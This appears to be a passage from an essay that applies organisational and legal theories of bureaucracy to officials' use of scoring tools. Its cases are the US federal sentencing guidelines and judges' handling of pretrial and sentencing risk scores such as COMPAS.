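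Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures exist because people expect organisations to have them. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called the underlying beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking, though some may be true. In their examples, a bus company has to serve its required routes even when the buses are nearly empty, and a sick employee has to see a doctor, with less importance placed on whether the treatment works.

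The structures that organisations are expected to have often get in the way of the work, and sometimes conflict with each other. Organisations cope by *decoupling*, which means that they keep their formal rules or tools in place, let staff work differently in practice, and avoid inspecting too closely. Meyer and Rowan noted that handing work to professionals helps, because managers and outsiders then assume that somebody competent is acting in good faith. People will often accept a qualified person's signature without asking for the error rates they would expect from a machine.

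In a computerised office, official procedure and actual practice can differ in two ways. The agency's manual may say that an officer reviews each result when she only has time to click. Or the program may be for show, while officers decide much as they did before, as researchers have observed in some criminal courts. The paperwork could look the same either way, so a signature and a score in the same file are not enough to show whether the officer or the program settled the case.

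Meyer and Rowan's article presented a theory and hypotheses. *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page about the article, lists the research they proposed, including tests of whether organisations that adopt more of the expected rules survive better and whether attempts at control produce ritual conformity.

Some evidence about human review is consistent with their view. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they did discuss research, they usually mentioned the limits of oversight, particularly people's tendency to rely too much on a program's advice, but they recommended human oversight anyway. One would expect this if human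 oversight were a structure that people take for granted, but also if legislators thought a person ought to be involved as a matter of principle, regardless of how many mistakes she catches. Green himself argues that such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto junior staff.

If Ruth's role exists for outsiders, we would expect her agency to count the cases officers review but not the errors they find. We would also expect it to appoint more reviewers after a critical audit, but to be slow to give each reviewer more time. If an agency slipped known errors into the queue and published how many its officers caught, that would be strong evidence against the theory, at least for that agency.

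### Calculation as protection

Meyer and Rowan assumed that outsiders trust professionals, but the historian Theodore Porter studied officials whom outsiders did not trust. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that fixed methods of calculation appeal most to officials whose authority is weak. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Members of a secure elite can say that a project is sound in their judgement, while officials facing suspicious opponents need to show that anyone using the method would have got the same answer. Porter disputed the usual view that calculation spread through government because it had worked well in the natural sciences.

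His evidence comes from comparing professions. In 1853, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could establish whether a life insurance company was sound, and that this took an expert's judgement. The engineers of the French state's roads and bridges corps were highly skilled at calculating costs and benefits, but their shared elite education and strong position in the state allowed them to treat the figures flexibly. The United States Army Corps of Engineers was more exposed to outside challenge. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, power companies and rival agencies all had reasons to attack the Corps's calculations. Over the following decades, these disputes pushed American officials towards ever stricter and more uniform methods.

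The French engineers are the most useful case in the comparison because they show that mathematical ability alone did not produce rigid rules. But the cases differ in country, period and law, so distrust may not have been the only cause of such rules.

*Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (Rogowski 2023) quotes a passage from the 1966 book in which Luhmann observed that whenever people who favour human decision-makers state their reasons precisely, they supply the basis for a new program. A strong profession can avoid this by refusing to be precise, but a weak one, whose critics demand exact reasons, may end up writing the rules that replace it.

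Porter's theory suggests that officers will rely on a score more when they are under attack. If a newspaper accused Ruth's office of handing out money too freely, she and her colleagues would probably depart from the program less often and mention the points more often in their letters. The American judges who followed detention recommendations more closely just before contested elections had plenty of prestige, so exposure to attack may matter more than rank. Unlike the Army engineers, who to some extent chose their calculation, Ruth didn't choose hers, but she can still use it to deflect criticism.

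This theory is in tension with the previous one, because Porter's officials get their authority from a number, while Meyer and Rowan's organisation gets it from a professional. Both may happen in one agency, because it has more than one audience. The points may reassure an auditor, and Ruth may reassure Daniel.

### Judges who said they had no choice

Officials also have to justify their decisions to themselves. Robert Cover, an American law professor, studied this in *Justice Accused* (1975), a book about judges before the Civil War who hated slavery but sent people back to it. The Constitution required the return of people who had escaped from slavery to another state, and Congress passed laws in 1793 and 1850 to enforce this. A judge whose conscience conflicted with these laws could apply them anyway, openly refuse, resign, or cheat by pretending the law was different. Cover found that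 antislavery judges generally applied the laws.

Cover noticed that the judges tended to defend themselves in the same ways. They gave their formal duty more weight, arguing that a refusal would threaten the Union or the rule of law and not just one statute. They fell back on a mechanical reading of the text, as if its words settled everything. And they placed the responsibility with the framers of the Constitution, Congress or the people. Cover explained this with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who act against their beliefs feel discomfort and try to reduce it.

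Cover worked from judges' opinions, letters and speeches. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, freed a young girl in 1836 because her owner had brought her into the state voluntarily. In 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia, and federal officers took him back there. Shaw was evidently willing to rule for freedom when he thought the law allowed it. Joseph Swan, chief justice of Ohio, wrote in 1859 that if a frightened slave begged him for protection, he might forget the law for a moment and hide him. But he joined a three-to-two majority that left in jail men who had helped a fugitive escape. His party refused to nominate him again, so it is hard to argue that he was only protecting his job.

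These sources show how the judges justified themselves, but they don't prove why the judges used this language. A judge who sincerely believed that his oath bound him would also have written about duty and the text. To show that discomfort produced this language, one would want to compare antislavery judges with judges who decided similar cases but had no objection to slavery.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, reviewed the book in 1975 and disputed its starting point, arguing that the law had left the judges other choices. In his view, the American constitutional system rested on principles of individual freedom, fair procedure and the states' authority to protect people within their borders, and these counted against the fugitive slave laws as a matter of law, not just of private morality. The 1850 law's procedures supported his argument, since it barred alleged fugitives from testifying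 and paid the official ten dollars for sending someone south but five for letting him go. Dworkin thought the judges went wrong because they had a bad theory of what law is.

Lower courts had less freedom to interpret the law than Dworkin's objection suggests, since the Supreme Court upheld the 1793 law in 1842 and the 1850 law in 1859. But the objection does not refute Cover's psychological account, and may even support it. If the law left judges more choice than they claimed, we need to explain why decent people thought it left them none.

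A points table makes two of the judges' defences easier to use, because the officer does read the result mechanically and somebody else did choose the weights. Cover's theory would be most useful where the officer has more power than she admits. For example, Ruth may tell Daniel that the system won't let her change the result when her supervisor could approve an exception. A researcher could compare what officers are allowed to do with what they tell claimants. If Cover is right, officers who privately dislike the results should understate their powers most. If contented officers understate theirs just as much, the reason may be that officers don't know what the manual allows.

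### Too many cases

Ruth has another claimant at eleven, so she doesn't have time to write a long opinion about her conscience, as Swan did. Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the pressure of cases shapes jobs like hers more than officials' principles do. A *street-level bureaucrat* is a public worker who deals directly with citizens and has discretion over their cases, such as a teacher, a police officer, a social worker or a judge in a busy lower court. As Green retells it, these workers face an "essential paradox" because they are supposed to treat everyone alike by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances.

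They never have enough time to do both. Extra money does not solve the problem for long, because a better service attracts more people. Workers therefore develop routines. They make people queue, give out less information, sort claimants into types, and concentrate on cases that are likely to go well. They also lower their own expectations of the job, and may decide that some claimants deserve less effort. These habits make the work bearable, and across an office they add up to the policy that the public gets, whatever the law requires. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the classical picture of bureaucracy, in which power lies with the supervisors who command the rules.

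One of the routines is to deny having any discretion. An official who says that the rules forbid an exception doesn't have to argue about it or think about whether she could have helped. Cover's judges did almost the same thing because of a conflict of conscience, whereas Lipsky's official does it to get through the day's work.

Lipsky drew on his own observations and many studies of police, schools, welfare offices and courts. This range of workplaces makes it less likely that he was describing the peculiarities of one profession. But he was assembling a general picture, and he didn't test the effects of caseload by varying it.

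A computer program is a ready-made routine that sorts people into categories and spares the officer from choosing between them, so she may welcome it when she is overloaded, even if she thinks it crude. If overload is the reason, she would follow the program more closely in busy weeks than in quiet ones, and depart from it more often if the agency halved her caseload. Busy weeks may also bring different kinds of claimant, so to test the effect of overload the agency would have to assign the lighter caseloads at random. If officers with time to spare followed the program just as closely, overload would not be the explanation. And if the program mostly gave Ruth more boxes to fill in, Lipsky would have no reason to expect her to like it.

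Pääkkönen and colleagues prefer another theory of where discretion goes, from the French sociologist Michel Crozier. He studied a state industrial monopoly whose rules were meant to control everything. Machine breakdowns were one of the few events the rules could not make predictable. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them a great deal of power because everyone else had to wait until they chose to do it. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that people in automated systems likewise keep their influence where the rules leave something uncertain. For Ruth, that point is the conversation about soup. Under Crozier's theory, she may also have a reason to keep "with difficulty" vague, since a precise definition would take away the little influence she has left.

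### Feelings as part of the job

Ruth also has to behave in a certain way while she gives people bad news. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term *emotional labour* for managing one's feelings and their display as part of a paid job. She observed flight attendant training at Delta Air Lines and interviewed attendants and debt collectors. Trainers asked the attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, while the collectors' employers wanted them to be suspicious and sometimes harsh.

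Hochschild distinguished between two ways workers show the emotions their jobs require. In *surface acting*, a worker changes only her expression, like an attendant who smiles at a passenger she can't stand. In *deep acting*, she tries to change the feeling itself, perhaps by imagining that the passenger is afraid of flying. A worker may burn out if she throws herself wholly into the role, or come to feel like a fraud if she keeps her distance from it. Hochschild worried that after years of such acting, workers lose track of which feelings are their own.

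Her fieldwork is vivid, but it could not show how common these harms were. Later research supports part of her argument. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe (2011) combined the results of 95 studies and found that people who did more surface acting had worse wellbeing, while the link with deep acting was much weaker. Most such studies measure people only once, so exhaustion may lead workers to do more surface acting.

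Benefits officers only partly fit Hochschild's definition. She had in mind jobs where the employer trains and supervises the worker's feelings, and she thought social workers, doctors and lawyers mostly supervise their own. An agency that gives Ruth a script for refusals and listens to her calls makes her job more like a flight attendant's.

Hochschild's work suggests that presenting a system's result as their own should be hardest on officers who disagree with it. Ruth must sound as though she has weighed Daniel's case and regrets the answer, although she did not choose it and thinks it wrong. An agency could test this by letting half its officers tell claimants that the program produced the total and that the officer cannot change it. If Hochschild is right, those officers should be less exhausted than the others after a few months, and the difference should be largest among those who dislike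 the table. The agency may be reluctant to try it. If claimants accept refusals partly because a person seems to have decided, telling them the truth would make Ruth's job easier but make it harder for the agency to get refusals accepted.

Deep acting may also protect the officer, because if she persuades herself that the table is usually right, she no longer has to pretend. Her good opinion of the system might then be a result of the job, as with Goffman's coolers. To find out, the agency would have to ask new officers what they think of the system before they sign their first refusal, and again later.

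### Control over the technique

Charles Derber, another American sociologist, thought that salaried professionals had made a kind of bargain. In *Managing Professionals* (1983), he distinguished two kinds of control that workers can lose. Factory workers lost control over technique when managers began to dictate each movement. Professionals in large organisations have mostly kept control over technique, but have lost control over the ends of their work, meaning what it is for and who benefits. An engineer in an arms company may decide how to design a guidance system, but not whether the company should make missiles.

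Derber described two ways of adapting. Some professionals stop thinking of the ends as their concern and treat the job as a set of technical problems. Others adopt the organisation's aims as their own, often by redefining what they wanted to achieve. For example, a social worker who once hoped to reduce poverty takes pride in helping her clients to cope. Both groups still have skilled and fairly independent work, and they feel the loss less sharply than a craftsman put to work on an assembly line.

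Derber compared professionals with nineteenth-century craft workers and drew mainly on existing research about salaried professions. His argument is plausible for engineers and doctors but weaker for occupations that never set the goals of their work. Legislatures have always decided what counts as a disability for benefit purposes, so a points table may have taken little from Ruth that her predecessors had. Some people also choose a profession because they enjoy the technique, and would not see others setting the goals as a loss.

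Of all these theories, Derber's gives the clearest reason for an officer to accept a nominal role without fear, exhaustion or a bad conscience. Ruth can take pride in putting nervous people at ease and getting useful answers from them, and the program does not interfere with that. In Hughes's terms, the agency has taken away her mandate and left her licence. One would therefore expect her memos to raise technical objections, such as to the wording of the cooking question, and seldom to ask whether 12 points is a fair threshold. A researcher could test this by counting how many of a few hundred staff complaints and union submissions concern technique and how many concern ends. An office where officers mostly attacked the threshold would not fit Derber's account.

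If the program also took over the interview, choosing the questions, recording the answers and deciding what "with difficulty" means, Ruth would lose her technique too. That would end the bargain, and Derber would expect her to start resisting. Her resistance would be weak evidence that the new program was worse for claimants than the old one, because she would have the same reason to resist even if it were better.

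## American judges and sentencing tables, from 1987

American federal judges lost some control over how they decided sentences to a calculation that anyone could do on paper, without a computer. They had long been free to choose almost any sentence within very wide limits. For crimes committed from November 1987, new sentencing guidelines turned the facts of a case into a number. A table then gave a narrow range of months for that number, but the judge still pronounced the sentence.

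### Reading the table

The table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. The Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* lists the steps. The court starts with a base level for the type of crime, then adds or subtracts levels for factors such as the defendant's role, any obstruction of justice and whether they accept responsibility. The total gives the row, and points for earlier convictions give the column.

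Suppose a man with no record robs a shop. Robbery starts at level 20, which carries a range of 33 to 41 months in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025). If he threatened to kill the cashier, the guidelines add two levels, and his range becomes 41 to 51 months. A guilty plea usually takes off two or three levels.

| Offence level | Category I (little or no record) | Category III | Category VI (longest record) |
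|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24–30 months | 30–37 | 51–63 |
| 20 | 33–41 months | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 22 | 41–51 months | 51–63 | 84–105 |

The Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984, decided how much each fact affected the sentence, but other people decided which facts counted. The prosecutor chose the charge and could agree with the defence on an account of the crime. A probation officer investigated and did the first calculation. The judge settled disputes about the facts, using a lower standard of proof than a jury would, and had to take some uncharged crimes into account.

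Once the judge had found that the robber's level was 20, she could normally choose only a sentence of 33 to 41 months. She could depart from that range if the case had a feature that the Commission had not adequately considered, but the Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* notes that the courts made this extremely hard to justify. A defendant who helped convict others could get a lower sentence, but generally only if the prosecutor asked for it. The judge, unlike Ruth, could look up the value of every fact in a published manual, but she could not change those values.

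### Why Congress wanted a table

Congress mainly wanted to stop judges from giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The Federal Judicial Center's *Mistretta v. United States* (2020) reprints a 1976 article in which Senator Edward Kennedy complained that one judge sentenced to rehabilitate, another to deter and a third simply to punish. He thought most judges were responsible, but Congress had given them no common standard. Conservatives such as Senator Strom Thurmond complained instead that judges were too lenient. The two senators' compromise became the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984.

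A 1974 study supported Kennedy's view. Fifty federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same case files, and their sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years to twenty. But judges may be less careful when nobody will go to prison. ProPublica later criticised the Supreme Court for relying on similar evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *Data cited in SCOTUS decision upholding Sentencing Commission was 'flimsy'*. One of the studies behind the Court's claim of widespread disparity used hypothetical cases and ignored plea bargains, which precede most real sentences.

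Stephen Breyer, an appeals judge who sat on the first Commission, defended its work in a 1988 article. The commissioners could not agree on a philosophy of punishment, so they started from typical past sentences. Counsel defending the guidelines told the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had asked for this starting point but left the Commission free to move sentences up or down. A judge whose sentences had been close to the average would therefore have found many of the ranges familiar. Drug crimes were an important exception, because the Commission tied their levels to harsh minimum sentences Congress had passed in 1986.

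### Judges who objected and then complied

Two San Diego judges were the first to strike down the guidelines, in February 1988. According to the opinion in *United States v. Brown* later that year, 116 district judges had declared them unconstitutional and 78 had rejected such challenges. By the following January, the Commission's own count of judges who had struck them down was more than 150, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Sentencing Rules*. These judges ruled on constitutional questions, particularly whether Congress could put judges on a commission that wrote such rules, though many of them may also have disliked the table.

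The Supreme Court upheld the Commission by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States*, in January 1989. John Mistretta had pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute cocaine, and the trial judge had followed the guidelines in sentencing him to eighteen months. The statute alone would have allowed anything from probation to twenty years. In dissent, Antonin Scalia called the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" that made law without answering to voters.

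Judges who had refused to use the guidelines now had to apply them. In Los Angeles, where most of the judges had kept to the old rules, the chief federal prosecutor expected many defendants to need new sentences. These judges had publicly called the guidelines unlawful, so their widespread compliance supports the view that officials obey because they think it is their duty. But defiance would also have achieved little, because prosecutors could appeal and would usually win. Fear of losing their jobs or pay is a poor explanation, since federal judges have tenure for life and Congress cannot cut their pay.

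J. Lawrence Irving, one of the San Diego judges who had ruled against the guidelines, complied with them for a while and then left the bench. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Quits S.D. Bench Over Sentencing Rules* (1990) describes one of his last big cases, the sentencing of the financier Richard Silberman for money laundering. The guideline range was 41 to 51 months. Irving said that he might have considered a shorter sentence because of Silberman's services to the community, and he complained that the guidelines had turned sentencing into a "numbers game". He then sentenced Silberman to 46 months when he could have chosen 41, so the table may have constrained him less in this case than his remarks suggested.

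He announced his resignation two days later, saying that the job was less fun than it used to be and that a judge could no longer do good by being lenient. He was a multimillionaire and could afford to resign. Only a handful of judges resigned over the sentencing rules. Similarly, few of Cover's antislavery judges had resigned over slavery.

Other judges protested without leaving. In 1993 two senior judges in New York, Jack Weinstein and Whitman Knapp, stopped taking drug cases, as their seniority allowed. The cases presumably went to colleagues, who had to use the same rules. In 1992 a Los Angeles judge named Letts told his courtroom that he would no longer apply the law "without protest" (Newton, 1992, *Judge Denounces Mandatory Sentencing*). He was objecting to the minimum sentences in drug statutes, not to the Commission's table, though critics often attacked the two together.

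Kate Stith, a former prosecutor who taught law at Yale, and José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, made the fullest attack on the guidelines in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They argued that the guidelines had dehumanised sentencing without making it more equal, and they wanted to return most of the power over sentences to judges. Cabranes told an audience that year that the guidelines were "a bad case of social science run amok", according to The Dartmouth's *Cabranes decries federal sentencing guidelines* (1998).

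Stith helped to test the last claim in a 1999 study with James Anderson and Jeffrey Kling. It compared judges who were assigned cases at random from the same pool, so their average sentences should have been about the same. Before the guidelines, the expected gap between two judges was about 17%, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993 it was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The table had apparently reduced disparity between judges, though only by about a month. But two judges' averages may match even if one is harsher on drug dealers and the other on fraudsters, so a defendant's sentence may still depend on which judge hears the case.

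Ronald Wright, a law professor who reviewed the book in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, agreed that the guidelines had failed. But he thought a system that gave judges almost exclusive control would fail just as completely.

### Bargaining over the facts

The guidelines gave both sides something precise to bargain over, although some defence lawyers had opposed them because they expected to lose room for plea bargains. The prosecutor in the robbery case can offer to leave the death threat out of the agreed facts, which would lower the robber's range from 41–51 months to 33–41 before the discount for pleading guilty. She can also drop a charge that carries a minimum sentence.

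Ilene Nagel, then a member of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer studied plea bargaining under the guidelines in the early 1990s by reading case files and interviewing lawyers and judges. They found that lawyers got round the guidelines in a substantial minority of guilty pleas, often because they thought the proper range was too harsh. Judges usually allowed it. A judge who approves such a bargain can impose a sentence she finds acceptable, and it appears in the file as a sentence within the range.

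Prosecutors therefore gained some of the discretion that judges had lost. Trials rarely check this power. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) shows that only about 2% of cases with plea information from October 2025 to March 2026 went to trial. A prosecutor may settle the most important fact in a phone call, while a judge has to decide in open court and give reasons.

### Watching for leniency

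Congress could not see much of this bargaining, but it could count how often judges departed from the range. The PROTECT Act of 2003, mainly a law about crimes against children, tightened control over departures for all crimes. Courts had to send the Commission their written reasons and other papers for each sentence, which the congressional judiciary committees could ask to see. Appeals courts had to review departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. The act also required the Commission to make departures much rarer. Judges could no longer grant the third level of the discount for a guilty plea without the prosecutor's agreement.

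Even before the act passed, the House Judiciary Committee was preparing to investigate a Minnesota judge, a Reagan appointee, because it thought he was too lenient in drug cases. FindLaw's *Why the Pending Bill That Would Limit Federal Judges' Sentencing Discretion* warned that more restrictions might drive judges to "unprincipled ways" of reaching sentences they considered fair. John Martin, a federal judge in New York, said he was leaving the bench because of congressional interference. According to Reason's *Judging Judges*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that trying to discourage departures could look like an effort to intimidate individual judges. The committee's chairman, James Sensenbrenner, replied that the growing number of departures was making sentencing unfair across the country.

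The share of sentences within the range rose from roughly 65% in 2002 to roughly 72% in early 2004. This may be because even judges with lifetime posts dislike being singled out, but the stricter appeals and the change in prosecutors' powers could also have caused the rise.

### When the table became advisory

Judges got much of their freedom back because of a dispute about juries. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence that, with his long record, carried a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found that he had dealt in far more of the drug and had obstructed justice. These findings, which the jury never made, raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a mandatory system of this kind violated the right to a jury trial. As the remedy, a different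 majority ruled, in an opinion by Breyer, by then a justice, that judges still had to consult the guidelines but no longer had to follow them.

Judges continued to use the sentencing tables after *Booker*. In the first year after the ruling, roughly 62% of sentences fell within the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives 48.6% for 2016, a low of 41.9% for 2022 and 51.5% for 2025. Prosecutors supported most of the below-range sentences in 2025. Judges went below the range with the prosecution's support in about 25% of cases, and without it in about 19%.

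The latest figure, from the Commission's preliminary data for October 2025 to March 2026, is 59.1%, but most of the increase may not reflect a change in how judges think. In November 2025 the Commission moved the discount for defendants in fast-track programmes, which mostly handle immigration cases, into the calculation of the range, so many sentences that would have counted as departures now count as within the range. Immigration cases, in which judges usually stay within the range, also rose from 38% of the total to 41%. Without immigration cases, the share is about 40% for 2025 and 43% for the later six months.

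The type of crime also explains part of the difference between courts. In 2025, 76.4% of sentences in western Texas fell within the range, compared with 11.8% in northern California, but the Texas court handles many immigration cases. Nationally, the share within the range was 69.8% for immigration cases and 29.0% for drug trafficking cases.

Some judges stay within the range because they agree with it. The low share of drug trafficking sentences within the range supports this, since drug offence levels were based more on Congress's minimum sentences than on past practice, and judges have openly criticised them. *A Slow Motion Lynching*, by Bennett, a federal judge who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, discusses the Supreme Court decisions that allow judges to reject a drug guideline because they disagree with its policy. But prosecutors request many of the lower drug sentences in return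 for help against other defendants, so the low share doesn't reflect judges' opinions alone.

Judges may also have stayed within the range because they feared reversal. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable, which made the range the safest choice. Later that year it told appeals courts to defer to trial judges who sentenced outside the range as well. If fear of reversal had been the main reason judges stayed within the range, the share of sentences within it would probably have dropped sharply at that point, but it declined gradually.

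A gradual decline fits habit better, because judges who had learned the job under the mandatory table were slowly retiring. Crystal Yang, one of the economists behind the bail studies, found that differences between judges' sentences roughly doubled after *Booker*, and that judges appointed after the decision followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. The newer judges may also have differed in their politics or careers, but the result is hard to explain if every judge who followed the table did so because they agreed with it.

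Judges may also stay close to the guideline range because they have just seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They almost always see it, because the law requires them to calculate the range before choosing a sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) tested the effect by having German legal professionals, most of them junior lawyers, roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. Those who rolled a three gave about five months on average, compared with about eight for those who rolled a nine.

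Anchoring alone cannot explain Yang's finding, because new and experienced judges see the same ranges. But anchoring could also affect sentences outside the range. A judge who thinks 41 months is too long may take off a quarter and give about 31, though she might have given 18 without the table. The Commission would count her as having rejected the guideline, even though it may have raised her sentence.

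## Judges and risk scores, 2002 to 2026

A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, whereas a sentencing table mostly measures what a defendant has already done. American courts use risk scores mainly to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Virginia introduced them into felony sentencing statewide in 2002. Scores for bail decisions spread further. About twelve places used them at the turn of the century, and by 2022 eleven entire states and 228 counties in other states did, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). The scores are nearly always advisory, so courts are a good place to see what officials do with a system they are free to refuse.

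### How a defendant becomes "high risk"

Kentucky's bail score from 2011 to 2013 was simple enough to add up by hand. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints its twelve questions. Suppose police arrest a man named Troy for shoplifting while he awaits trial on another charge.

| Question | Points available | Troy's points |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
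| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Earlier failure to appear (felony or misdemeanour) | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Six other questions, on matters such as violent convictions and escape | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, so Troy was high risk by one point. He would have been moderate risk if the pretrial officer, the court employee who interviews defendants after arrest, had reached his employer and confirmed that he had a job.

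According to Albright, the officer phoned a judge within 24 hours and went through the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, so she could not tell that Troy was just over the cutoff, or that half of his total came from one question.

Kentucky's pretrial service chose the points in its risk score by fitting a statistical model to the state's past cases. The Public Safety Assessment, used in more than 40 counties, adds up points for nine factors in much the same way. COMPAS, a commercial product, is harder to inspect because it has far more inputs and its maker treats the calculation as a trade secret.

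The officers who administer the risk tools can override them, as judges can, according to Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people who work on pretrial cases in eight jurisdictions. An officer who calls Troy's employer a second time may affect his bail as much as the judge does, but the file will show only that his job was verified.

### What the Loomis ruling requires of a judge

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns COMPAS. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on each of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret calculation, that his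 sentence should depend on him and not on statistics about groups, and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use a risk score. They may consider it, but it must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. The score must also come with a written warning that its calculation is secret, that it relies on group data, and that studies have raised the question of whether such tools overrate the risk of minority defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

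The Wisconsin court could accept the tool because a judge still made the decision. The court therefore had a legal reason to want a person deciding, whether or not she made the sentence more accurate. Green includes the case among policies that let governments use an algorithm only if a person oversees it.

The condition is difficult to enforce. A judge who simply follows the score can usually find other reasons in the file, since a long record both raises the score and justifies a longer sentence. Loomis's judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but no one, including him, could check. The written warning also helps little, because judges learn from it that the score could be wrong, but not by how much or for whom.

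### Judges who took little notice

Early fieldwork found many judges paying little attention to risk scores, though some critics had feared they would follow them blindly. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared criminal courts with online newsrooms, where software ranks articles by how many people read them. In both places Christin found decoupling, the gap between official tools and actual practice that Meyer and Rowan had described. Staff protected their usual ways of working by dragging their feet, gaming the tool and criticising it openly. In court, foot-dragging can mean leaving the score unread, and gaming means adjusting the inputs until the score matches one's own opinion. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* quotes her view that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think".

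Brayne and Christin later compared the court fieldwork with a study of police. They traced the resentment in both to fears that the tools would make people's skills unnecessary and that managers would use the tools to watch staff. They also argued that algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, as happened with Riley's pretrial officers.

Fieldwork of this kind can show that judges ignore scores but not how many do. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. These results are partly compatible with Christin's, because a judge who never opens the score will still match it whenever she and the tool would both have released the defendant.

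Pennsylvania's risk score was the most thoroughly neglected. The legislature ordered a risk score for sentencing in 2010, and courts began using one in July 2020, after years of public objections, many about racial bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how the state's sentencing commission tried to satisfy the critics by removing the most controversial parts. The tool still computed a score from 0 to 18, with five points for anyone under 21 and none for anyone over 49, but judges no longer saw it. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, their form showed "Additional Information", meaning they should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, it showed "NA".

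Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Several did not know where it was on the form. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission also analyzed how often judges ordered reports and found no change. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues, so judges overall may have neglected it even more.

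Few of these judges objected to using data. Most followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more statistics, such as evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. One judge who was enthusiastic about risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool that the county already had. About half worried that a formula would miss a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But the most common reason for ignoring the tool was that judges found it useless. They already had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Ordering a report could also keep a low-risk defendant in jail for another two months while someone wrote it.

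Pennsylvania is a poor test of whether judges resist algorithms, because the commission had removed nearly everything that a judge might have followed or resisted.

### Scores that changed some decisions

Judges in Virginia responded to defendants' risk scores, at least at first. In a study first circulated in 2019, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac used the state's sentencing records to compare similar felony defendants before and after Virginia introduced the scores, and on either side of the cut-off for low risk. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences, and those with low scores received shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

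The judges also consistently departed from the scores by being lenient to young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. They might have accepted every prediction and still disagreed with the recommendation, because they were considering how much punishment a nineteen-year-old deserved, which the tool did not assess. If they had strictly followed the tool's recommendations, young people would have served longer. Other departures are harder to defend. According to Pruss, the same research found that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

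In Kentucky the effect faded too. In a 2018 article, Stevenson used more than a million criminal cases to study a June 2011 law that required judges to consider the risk level when setting bail. Bail practice changed sharply, but the number of people released from jail rose only a little, and over the next few years judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests rose slightly. Esthappan reads the article as showing that judges lost interest as administrators stopped promoting the tool. These results are old and come from a checklist that Kentucky replaced in 2013, but they are a reason not to judge any tool by its first year.

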